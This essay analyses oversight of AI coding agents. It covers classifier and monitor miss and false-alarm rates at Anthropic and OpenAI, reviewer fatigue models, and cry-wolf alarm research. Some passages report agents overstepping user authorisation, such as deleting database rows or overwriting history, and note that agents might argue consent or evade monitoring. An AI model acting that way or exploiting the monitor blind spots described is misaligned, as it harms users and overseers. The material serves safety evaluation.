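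A hit rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, but in an earlier test on real traffic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Users reject 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If all of those rejections were false alarms, the testers' hit rate would imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, compared with about 3.9 for the classifier. These estimates are rough because they combine data from different groups of people and different versions of the software. Still, the gap is much too large to close by telling people to be more suspicious, which would mainly lower their threshold for rejecting a prompt.

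Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless auto mode sessions, the 2.4% would fall without auto mode being any safer.

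Engineers can repair a classifier once they know what it misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that its classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Training can improve people too, as Pritchett and Fleming found with airline pilots, but a company has to train each new reviewer, while it can copy a repaired classifier to every user the same day.

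### What a second automated look adds

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. Claude Code first allows actions that can't do much damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding.

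Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
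| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Raising the fast filter's threshold would also reduce false alarms and increase misses, but the second stage does this with fewer misses. If the fast filter's scores followed bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would make it miss about 41% of the overeager ones. With the second stage, the classifier misses 17%. Reasoning makes better use of the same evidence, raising the sensitivity from about 2.9 to about 3.6.

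With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that everyone overlooked. The classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

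The user could easily correct this kind of error because they know what "clean up" was supposed to cover. If they never wrote that down, an automated reviewer can't recover it by reasoning further about the transcript. Anthropic's experiment couldn't detect the user's advantage, because its commands were clearly dangerous and its testers had no wishes of their own about the code. A screening system should therefore ask the user what they meant, but decide for itself whether a command is destructive.

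Persuasive text is also easier to withhold from software than from people. Anthropic shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue that a deletion is safe since the user "implicitly approved it". The classifier also doesn't see what the agent's tools returned. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, but without them it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is about to cancel or made it up.

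When the classifier blocks something, Claude Code usually tries a safer route, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry and needs no human attention. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has more reason to look closely than they would with a routine prompt.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment suggests that few people check that carefully, at least after the first few dozen prompts.

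### From activation probes to a human response

Auto mode evaluates individual actions before they happen. OpenAI's internal monitoring examines longer stretches of activity, often while the agent is still working, and its last stage is human review. In October 2026, OpenAI listed four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

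OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how such a system passes a case along. Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity rather than its words, run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computation. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

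Cost is much of the reason for this arrangement. If the probes pass on 1% of the activity, the next layer can use 100 times as much computation on each case as it could if it examined everything, for the same total. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. A company could not hire enough people to look at every token.

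OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's rule, a team that is still unsure about an alert after half an hour has to stop the run, whereas a reviewer who is unsure about an ordinary alert can close it or leave it open while the agent carries on. The rule guards against bias, because research staff whose training run is at stake have a reason to find an alert unconvincing. It is practical only because automated layers have already removed most of the false alarms. The same rule could stop hundreds of harmless runs if it applied to the thousand false alerts a day in the worked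 example.

This process is slower than auto mode, which stops a command before it runs. If the system and the teams each take their full 30 minutes, an agent could have an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That may be soon enough to interrupt a training run that is going wrong, but it is too late to stop an agent from copying a password, which takes seconds.

An earlier version of the monitoring sent people too little work to tire them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about seven moderate-severity alerts a day, which one person could have read in well under an hour. There were no alerts of the highest severity in those five months, either because nothing that serious happened or because the monitor missed it. Staff therefore had no real cases of that severity to practise on, and pilots' weak responses to rare TCAS advisories suggest that this lack of practice matters.

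### What happens when nobody answers

An alert that only informs people is useless if they don't read it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session on its own and alert the user. The user then reviews what the agent was doing and can let it continue if the monitor was wrong.

With this arrangement, an agent stays paused while its user is at lunch. When OpenAI's system pages three teams, the teams have to pause the activity themselves, so it would keep running if nobody answered. Paging several teams makes that less likely, though each team may assume that another is dealing with it. An alert that acted on its own would have helped the controllers at Julian and El Cajon more, but no one can pause an aircraft. Software agents are unusual in that stopping them is often safe.

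However, if a false alarm pauses an agent at midnight, the agent may do nothing until morning, and a user who finds this has happened three nights running will look for a way to turn the monitor off. A false alarm does more harm the longer the user takes to come back, so the threshold for a pause should be higher when agents work unattended. It should also be higher when stopping halfway could itself do damage, such as in the middle of moving a database.

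The pause also doesn't prevent careless answers. The user who decides whether to resume is the person who most wants the work finished, and "resume" is as easy to click as "approve". Making pauses rare should help, because a user who sees one a month, with an explanation of what the agent did, is more like someone reviewing a plan than someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt. Nobody has reported how often users resume sessions that they should have stopped, and a company that relies on this design needs to find out.

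### Reviewers with a limited capacity

Companies could also keep people in charge of more decisions by sending them more cases, but Turan (2026), an independent researcher, uses a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to argue that beyond some point this makes a system less safe. Turan imagines one guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. If the second guard's reviewer is clicking "approve" by reflex by the three-hundredth action, a dangerous one late in the day will get through, even though most people would call that guard safer. The first guard's reviewer would have read the dangerous action properly.

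In the model, a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person, which Turan calls escalation. The chance that the person judges an action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have already been sent:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do without making a mistake. Each review beyond C lowers reliability by the slope, which Turan sets at 0.02, or two percentage points, until reliability reaches its minimum, r_min, of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 60% reliable at a load of 45 and 20% reliable at a load of 65 or more.

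Dangerous actions can get through if the guard escalates too little and allows some itself, or if it escalates so much that the reviewer wears out and approves them. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult, and compared the best escalation rate with sending every action to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
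|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, allowing 28% of the actions without human review cuts the danger that gets through from 39% to 22%. Turan penalizes allowing the worst kind of action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and with a perfectly reliable reviewer who didn't tire, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. This supports the low threshold argued for in the previous sections, but the model shows how that argument can fail when each alert leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next.

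The absolute numbers don't apply to real monitoring. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, whereas dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, and the guard was bad at telling these hard cases apart. But the tradeoff in screening doesn't depend on how common danger is. In an overloaded queue, removing one early case moves every later case forward one place. Each of the 40 reviews on the declining part of the curve then becomes two percentage points more reliable, for a total gain equal to 0.8 of a perfect review. Removing a case therefore helps if it is less than about 80% as likely to be dangerous as the typical case behind it, and a guard that can identify such cases should screen them out.

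The result depends on an assumed fatigue curve. Turan didn't measure any reviewers, and says that the result follows from assuming they tire and that a study of real people would be needed to make it an empirical finding. The model also has no breaks, so load only accumulates, and it can describe a single shift but not a month of them. It counts only how many cases a reviewer has seen, which makes true and false alerts equally tiring. If false alerts do more harm than true ones, screening them out is worth more than the model implies.

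Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of how a real curve might look, and it fits Turan's assumed curve badly. Turan assumes that reviewers start at 100% and never fall below 20%. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%. Their performance declined as expected, but most of the failure was there from the start. If reviewers of AI alerts behave like those testers, keeping the queue short will help only a little, and companies will also need to change what they ask people to judge. If reviewers behave more like people reading a plan, they may start much higher, and preventing a decline matters more.

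Another assumption of the model is that each action has a correct answer, and Turan's other results cast doubt on this. The reference labels were one person's judgments. Turan then had a language model label the same actions as three personas, a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did. But if they differ at all in how much risk they accept, some alerts will seem a nuisance to one reviewer and a near miss to another, and a company has to decide which reviewer the automated screen should imitate.

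### Misses that no person sees

The obvious objection to screening is that it hides mistakes. If a person wrongly closes an alert, an investigator can still find the record later, but if software discards the case first, no one may ever know it existed. Each additional layer of screening may also discard a dangerous case. If four layers each pass on 90% of the dangerous cases they receive, only about 66% reach a person, even though every layer looks good when tested separately. A company therefore needs to know how many dangerous cases get through all the layers.

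People's misses are hidden too, which weakens the objection that automated reviewers hide theirs. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 910 dangerous commands, and in ordinary use those approvals would have looked like all the others. A person's approval may even hide a mistake better, because everyone afterwards assumes that someone checked. Software can store its score and reasons for every alert it dismisses, and an auditor can search those records.

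OpenAI lists three ways it evaluates its monitoring: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitoring. The recorded incidents and simulated attacks have known answers, so they can be used to measure how many dangerous cases reach a person. But they contain only dangers that somebody has already noticed or imagined. To find others, someone has to check cases the monitor did not flag. These are normally picked at random, so that the selection doesn't inherit the monitor's blind spots.

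Random samples are good at finding common problems. If a logging fault hid 1% of trajectories from the monitor, or agents had picked up a bad habit that appeared in 1% of runs, a sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would contain about ten examples. A sample can also help a company discover that its definition of "dangerous" leaves out something people care about.

Random checks of unflagged runs are nearly useless for finding rare misses. The monitor in the worked example misses one dangerous run a day among the roughly 999,000 it doesn't flag. Reviewers who also read 1,000 unflagged runs every day would roughly double their workload and find a missed run about once in three years. If they found no dangerous runs in a random sample of 3,000, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow about 1,000 missed dangerous runs a day. To show that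 the monitor misses no more than ten a day, they would have to read about 300,000 unflagged runs and find no dangerous ones, which would take one person more than twelve years.

Those figures assume that auditors notice every dangerous run they open. But reading unflagged runs is the most monotonous job in the system, because they contain even fewer real cases than the alerts do. If auditors caught only 13.6% of the dangerous runs they read, as Anthropic's testers did, finding nothing in 3,000 runs would be compatible with about 7,000 missed runs a day. Someone who spends five minutes on a trajectory will probably do better than someone glancing at a command. A company can measure what share auditors catch by slipping known dangerous runs into the sample.

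An audit sample catches more misses if the company draws more of it from the cases where misses are most likely, which are those that an early layer flagged and a later one dismissed. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter flagged and the second stage then cleared about 8% of all harmless actions and roughly 10% of all overeager ones. The filter let through more than 90% of the harmless actions and under 7% of the overeager ones without flagging them. If real traffic has the same proportions, a dismissed case is about 18 times as likely to be overeager as one that the filter never flagged. Auditors should still read some cases that no layer flagged, since only those can reveal a danger that every layer misses.

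Sampling also happens too late to stop the actions it catches. An audit that finds a missed data leak can lead to a better monitor, but the data has already left. For the most harmful actions, a company needs protections that don't depend on the monitor detecting them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach, and safeguards that block actions outright. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions. That advice is sound only if few actions count as consequential. A developer who applies it to every command will recreate the stream of prompts that people approve 97% of the time.

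## Do false alerts make people ignore true ones?

Someone still has to respond to the alerts that software doesn't screen out. Those who want fewer nuisance alerts and those who favor a low alert threshold disagree about whether false alerts weaken that response, and each side can cite a study of US air traffic controllers. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended reducing nuisance alerts, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes.

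### How two studies of controllers led to opposite advice

Allendoerfer and colleagues counted alerts that needed no action, while Wickens and colleagues asked whether more true alerts went unanswered at centres with more false ones. Both findings can be right, because people can respond to every useful alert even if most alerts are useless.

Neither team found that false alerts did harm in its sample. Their advice differs because Allendoerfer and colleagues also relied on evidence of desensitisation from other fields, while Wickens and colleagues treated the lack of a visible cry-wolf effect as a reason to leave the algorithms largely unchanged. The data support removing useless alerts when no true alerts are lost, for example by not alerting controllers who aren't involved in the situation. They give much less support for raising the alert threshold and accepting more misses.

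The two studies also can't show whether a controller who did nothing had checked the alert first, because radio recordings and radar tracks don't capture such checks. Laboratory experiments can log them.

### Alarms that people can't check

Psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect, the idea that frequent false alarms make people respond slowly or not at all, in the laboratory since at least the 1980s. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites several works that support this idea, including Breznitz's *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984).

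They also summarise two experiments that measured how people's responses depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or more, but clearly shifted to slow responses at 25%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms with a PPV of 25%, 50% or 75%. Most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% of participants answered every alarm at 75% or none at 25%.

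Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 75% of them, they make the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). They would be right 75% of the time if they answered every alarm. Matching is much more dangerous when true alarms are rare. In the worked example, a reviewer who matched the PPV would act on a random 0.9% of alerts. The monitor raises nine real alerts a day, but the reviewer would act on one only about every twelve days.

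Manzey and colleagues studied a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 participants. They used the simulated chemical plant described earlier, where students order chemicals and decide which containers to repair. The alarm system always caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%. Any difference in how people treated the alarms therefore came from the base rate, not from a change in the detector.

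In the first experiment, the 56 students could not check the alarms. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer marking each wrong decision, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the system was right. By the second block of 100 containers, students answered almost every alarm when the PPV was 70% or 90%, but only about 16% of alarms when it was 10%.

That 16% is an average over students who behaved very differently, so its slight resemblance to probability matching doesn't show that each student was matching. Of the 12 students in the 10% group, 7 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 4 answered about a fifth of them, and 1 answered nearly all of them. Across the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly all alarms. Four of these 16 were in the 50% group, where half the alarms were true.

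This is a clear cry-wolf effect, but most of these students weren't making a mistake. Each right decision gained them 2 points and each wrong one lost them 2, so when fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring all of them earned the most points. It also left more time for the other task. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". When a miss is much worse than a false alarm and people can't check whether an alarm is true, the researchers recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with TCAS.

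### Alarms that people can check

The second experiment let 80 students check an alarm before deciding. A check always revealed whether the container was faulty, but it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The researchers expected students to check mostly when the PPV was near 50%, and to go on ignoring alarms that were nearly always false.

The students checked almost all of the alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half in the second block, and none ignored as many as 90%. The third experiment made each check longer, and the fourth added another task, opening and closing valves in a set order to replace coolant. The last column of the table shows how many people ignored at least 90% of alarms, or at least 80% in the third experiment.

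| Experiment | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response at a PPV of 10% | People who ignored nearly all alarms at a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore | 7 of 12 |
| 2 | 8 seconds | 1 | Check | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 14 seconds | 1 | Check | 1 of 12 |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | 3 of 12 |

Whether participants could check an alarm mattered far more than how long the check took. Nearly doubling the time slightly reduced the number of checks at every PPV, but participants didn't ignore alarms as widely as in the first experiment. The extra task had a larger effect than the added time. With it, participants ignored most alarms when the PPV was 10%, but still checked most of them when it was 30% or 50%. Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload.

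Other experiments by Bliss also suggest that being able to check alarms affects how people respond to them. In a 2003 review of his own studies, which used PPVs of 50% to 75%, at most 12% of participants treated all alarms alike when they could look at further evidence, compared with as many as 52% when they couldn't.

The second experiment also shows that counting responses can be misleading. Students with a PPV of 10% made the right decision about 98% of their alarms, which meant leaving about nine in ten containers alone. An observer who recorded only repairs would have counted the alarms for those containers as unanswered, much as in the first experiment, where many students really were ignoring alarms.

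Students even checked more than their pay justified. With a PPV of 10%, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which 4 were true. Catching those four rather than missing them was worth 16 points. But in the groups with a PPV of 50% or less, students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per block than those who couldn't, which lost them about 21 points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people dislike missing a fault more than acting on a false alarm, even when the penalties are equal. The cover story about running a chemical plant may have strengthened this tendency.

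Students made worse decisions about alarms because the alarms were more reliable. When 90% of alarms were true (a PPV of 90%), many students repaired flagged containers without checking, and only 87% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Unnecessary repairs can't explain all of the 13% that were wrong, because only about 10% of the alarms were false, so students must also have failed to repair some faulty containers.

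These results fit the field study by Wickens and colleagues, which didn't find a cry-wolf effect. Between 42% and 72% of alerts were true at the five control centres, and controllers could check any alert against the traffic on their screens. In the laboratory, people with a similar PPV and a quick way to check alarms didn't ignore them in large numbers, even with an extra task. The field study therefore gives little evidence about how people respond when only 10% or 1% of alerts are true.

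The experiments have limits, though. A check took seconds and removed all doubt, whereas a person investigating a real alert may spend several minutes and still be unsure. Each block lasted about 13 minutes, and even in the group with the fewest faults, one container in twenty was faulty. Months of alerts that are almost never true could have an effect that half an hour in a laboratory can't show.

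### Whether false alarms also damage trust in silence

False alarms might also make people less willing to rely on the system when it is silent. Wiczorek and colleagues found this with their red and green cues, and an earlier experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) is the best-known evidence for it. Students flew a simulated aircraft with one of two aids for a secondary task, each right 60% of the time. One aid caught every event but gave false alarms in 80% of harmless cases, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 80% of events.

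False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. In *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated how each aid changed performance on the secondary task compared with having no aid. The aid with false alarms made performance worse by more than two standard deviations on both measures, a very large effect. The aid that missed events had no statistically significant effect on either. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

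However, the aid with false alarms was an extreme case. The figures imply that half of the cases were real events, so the aid raised an alarm in 90% of all cases. People had few chances to rely on its silence, and they may have stopped paying attention to it because it alarmed so often.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their first experiment, students in the groups with a PPV of 10%, 30% and 50% all trusted the green light, which was right at least 86% of the time. But those students couldn't check a green light either, so they had little alternative to trusting it.

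When students could check, they were very sensitive to misses. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when the lights were right 98% of the time, but about 40% when the lights were right 93% of the time. In the fourth experiment, where participants had more to do, the same drop in accuracy raised checking to only about 9%. The PPV rose from 10% to 30% between these groups, so false alarms can't explain why trust in the green light fell.

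Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested whether the perceived danger matters. They had 72 students look at blurred digits for one second and decide, with help from an imperfect cue, whether a 3 was present. They told half the students that the task was cancer screening with an alarm system, and the other half that it was sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Students gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and they could give up 2 points to see the digits for another three seconds.

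In one version of the system, which was prone to false alarms, 60% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 60%). In another version, 80% were. In both, silence was correct 80% of the time. Students using the version prone to false alarms re-checked most often in the cancer scenario, after both alarms and silence, but least often in the tissue scenario. So false alarms seemed to reduce trust in silence, but only when the task sounded dangerous.

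This evidence is weak, because each combination of scenario and system had only about 12 students. Students also re-checked "no target" cues more than "target" cues when both were equally accurate, which suggests that much of the extra checking came from a fear of missing a target. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards that explanation.

False alarms may not always make people pay less attention. When checking again is easy and the danger seems serious, people may check more often, which takes time but can catch dangers that the system missed.

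### What the 70% figure measures

People often cite a finding by Wickens and Dixon (2007) that an automated aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. If that threshold applied to the share of alerts that are true, almost every alert about a rare danger would do more harm than good.

It doesn't apply to that share. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon defined reliability as overall accuracy:

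reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases

A system's overall accuracy can be very different from its PPV. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%, while overall accuracy ranged only from about 61% to 76%. The difference is even greater when dangers are rare. The monitor in the worked example has an accuracy of 99.9% and a PPV of 0.9%. A monitor that never raised an alert would be even more accurate, at 99.999%, because only 10 runs in a million are dangerous.

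Allendoerfer and colleagues were therefore wrong to compare the 70% figure with their nuisance rate, and their case for reducing nuisance alerts needs other evidence. A nuisance rate leaves out the times when the system was correctly silent, which a measure of accuracy includes. It also counts alerts about real conflicts that a controller was already handling as nuisances, while a measure of accuracy counts them as hits.

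Rein and colleagues show how much a warning tool's measured accuracy depends on whether correct silences count. They calculated the accuracy of the Conflict Probe, the FAA's long-range conflict warning tool, using about 17,000 encounters between aircraft in traffic from the Washington centre. With the best settings, accuracy was 96% if every correct silence counted and 19% if none did, which puts the same software either far above or far below the 70% line. Many of the silences involved aircraft so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, and the researchers couldn't say how many silences should count.

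The 70% figure is also uncertain. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether an aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%.

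Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues described above. Without those two, the analysis would not have found a crossover point.

Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the PPV and how much an aid helped. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), only 23% of alerts were true, but the aid still improved performance by at least one standard deviation. The PPV may still matter, because the studies mostly used conditions in which a cry-wolf effect is least likely. Most gave people a single task, only one concerned air traffic control, and all of them let people see the underlying data.

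### A simulation with professional controllers

The FAA later set out to test reliability directly. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2016), Willems, Masalonis and colleagues had eight experienced controllers each work twelve 50-minute runs in a busy simulated sector. They planned to vary the Conflict Probe's overall accuracy in five steps from about 60% to 86%, mostly by changing how many false alerts it gave. They also compared showing its alerts on the controller's main radar display with showing them only on a second display beside it.

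The researchers could not test reliability as planned because a software fault kept the simulator from passing on the settings, so every run used the same ones. They discovered this only when they analysed the data. They could still compare the two display positions, and an older and a newer version of the probe's algorithm.

Controllers reported many nuisance alerts only when the main display showed alerts from the older algorithm. That was also the only condition in which the main display showed yellow alerts, which warn that aircraft might come too close if they stray somewhat from their predicted paths. The controllers may therefore have been complaining about the yellow alerts rather than the older algorithm. Despite the nuisance alerts, nearly all the controllers said they were prepared to trust the probe, whichever algorithm they used.

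A second fault made some alerts look like ordinary red alerts on the main display when they should have appeared in a muted colour. These alerts concerned conflicts that would arise only if an aircraft went on to a height it didn't yet have permission to fly at. Controllers often realised early on that some red alerts were for aircraft at different heights. In the recordings, the researchers saw little or no sign of controllers acting on clearly false alerts. Controllers kept using the other alerts, so they seem to have learned to dismiss a recognisable kind of false alert without ignoring the rest. But the researchers didn't measure how often controllers responded to true alerts, so they could have missed a small cry-wolf effect.

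Controllers who had given an aircraft an altitude that would cause a conflict corrected it faster when an alert appeared on the main display, taking an average of about 26 seconds, compared with about 63 seconds otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, though based on only 22 cases.

An alert in the wrong place can go unanswered even if nobody has learned to distrust it. The only loss of separation in the experiment happened when the alerts were on the second display. A controller cleared an aircraft to descend through the altitudes of two others. The second display already showed muted alerts for both conflicts, and these turned red when the controller entered the new altitude. The controller acted only after the ordinary conflict alert went off 24 seconds later, and then said, "Didn't see that."

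The main display had a drawback too, as observers rated controllers' awareness of aircraft positions lower when it showed the probe's alerts. Controllers were apparently reacting to alerts instead of finding conflicts themselves. An independent view of the traffic is probably what protects controllers from a cry-wolf effect, and a prominent and useful alert could gradually weaken that protection.

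Willems and colleagues conclude that controllers would accept a probe less reliable than the one already in use. Acceptance is weaker evidence than performance, and these eight controllers may have been unusually willing to work with the probe because they came from a national user team for the software that includes it. The simulation is still some evidence that professionals don't abandon an alerting system as soon as it becomes a nuisance.

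### When the effect appears

False alerts make people ignore true ones in some conditions. The evidence is strongest for people who can't check for the danger themselves. Many of them ignore nearly all alarms once half or more are false. Almost nobody ignores alarms this way if they can check each one in a few seconds, unless they also have too much else to do.

High workload has the next best support, but Manzey and colleagues found that it restored the effect only when the PPV was as low as 10%. Alerts are most useful to people who are busy with something else, so this is still a serious problem for any system with a low PPV.

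There is less evidence about time-consuming checks. Increasing the checking time from 8 to 14 seconds made little difference, but both are short. These experiments didn't test checks that take several minutes. A five-minute check displaces much more work, so people will presumably skip it more often, particularly if it usually leaves them unsure.

If nearly every alert is false, people may stop responding even when they have a good independent view of the situation. Some controllers using the faulty West African system said they suppressed its alarms, although they could see the traffic. Fewer than 1% of its alerts were true, a much lower rate than any Manzey and colleagues tested.

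An experiment to settle the matter would need to vary the PPV, the share of alerts that are true, from about 50% down to 1%. At each level, it should also vary how long a check takes and how much other work people have. The number of alerts should vary separately from the PPV, so that some people receive 20 a day and others 200 with the same PPV. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether people stopped responding because the alerts were usually false or because there were too many.

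The penalty for a miss would have to be high enough that checking every alert was the best policy. Otherwise, people who ignored alerts might be making a sensible choice, as in the first chemical plant experiment. The true alerts would have to warn of dangers that participants couldn't have noticed beforehand, since a controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need to trust the alert. The experimenters would have to record both whether people looked at the evidence and what they decided.

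Such an experiment would take many hours of reviewers' time. To reliably detect a fall in correct responses from 95% to 85%, it would need about 140 true alerts in each condition, even if every response were independent of the others. With a PPV of 1%, that means showing people about 14,000 alerts. Checking them would take about 117 hours at 30 seconds each, or nearly 1,200 hours at five minutes each. All the runs in the FAA's 2016 simulation took 80 hours.

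## Do findings about air traffic controllers hold for people who review AI?

The field study of air traffic control found no cry-wolf effect, but about half of the controllers' alerts were true and they could check each one quickly. Most of the differences between their job and reviewing AI systems make the effect more likely for AI reviewers.

### How the two jobs differ

Controllers have often seen a conflict before the alert goes off, whereas a reviewer usually knows nothing about a case until the alert arrives. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who oversee AI agents mostly review the work afterwards and do little monitoring in real time. Those developers at least know what they asked for, but a reviewer who receives alerts about other people's agents may first have to work out the request from the trajectory. This makes each alert slower to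 check, and reviewers are more tempted to skip a slow check when the alert is probably false, so the lack of context makes a cry-wolf effect more likely.

The flagged action can also come long after its cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Typically, the first error came about a fifth of the way through a run, and the gap between that error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, so a patient reader could have found it. These were ordinary mistakes rather than dangerous actions, and people checked few of the model's annotations. Still, a reviewer can't take in a long trajectory at a glance, as a controller can with two converging aircraft.

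A controller finds out within minutes whether a conflict was real, but a reviewer who closes an alert may never learn whether that was the right decision. This poor feedback makes a cry-wolf effect more likely. A real alert that the reviewer wrongly closes looks like one more false one, which can make distrust self-confirming. In the worked example, about 1 alert in 112 is real. A team that recognised only 3 of the 9 real cases each day would believe the figure was about 1 in 340, and would have even less reason to read the next alert closely.

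Separation between aircraft can be measured as a distance, but people disagree about which of an AI agent's actions are risky, as Turan's AI raters did. Alerts that a reviewer considers overcautious make a cry-wolf effect more likely. The effect is also harder to measure, because investigators may disagree about which alerts the reviewer should have acted on.

Employers select and train air traffic controllers, whereas AI reviewers range from security specialists to whoever started the agent. Less prepared reviewers will find each check harder and be more likely to give up on it. Aircraft also don't try to avoid notice, but AI agents might. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that evade monitoring among the failures that concern safety researchers. Reviewers would more easily mistake true alerts about such an agent for false ones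 and dismiss them.

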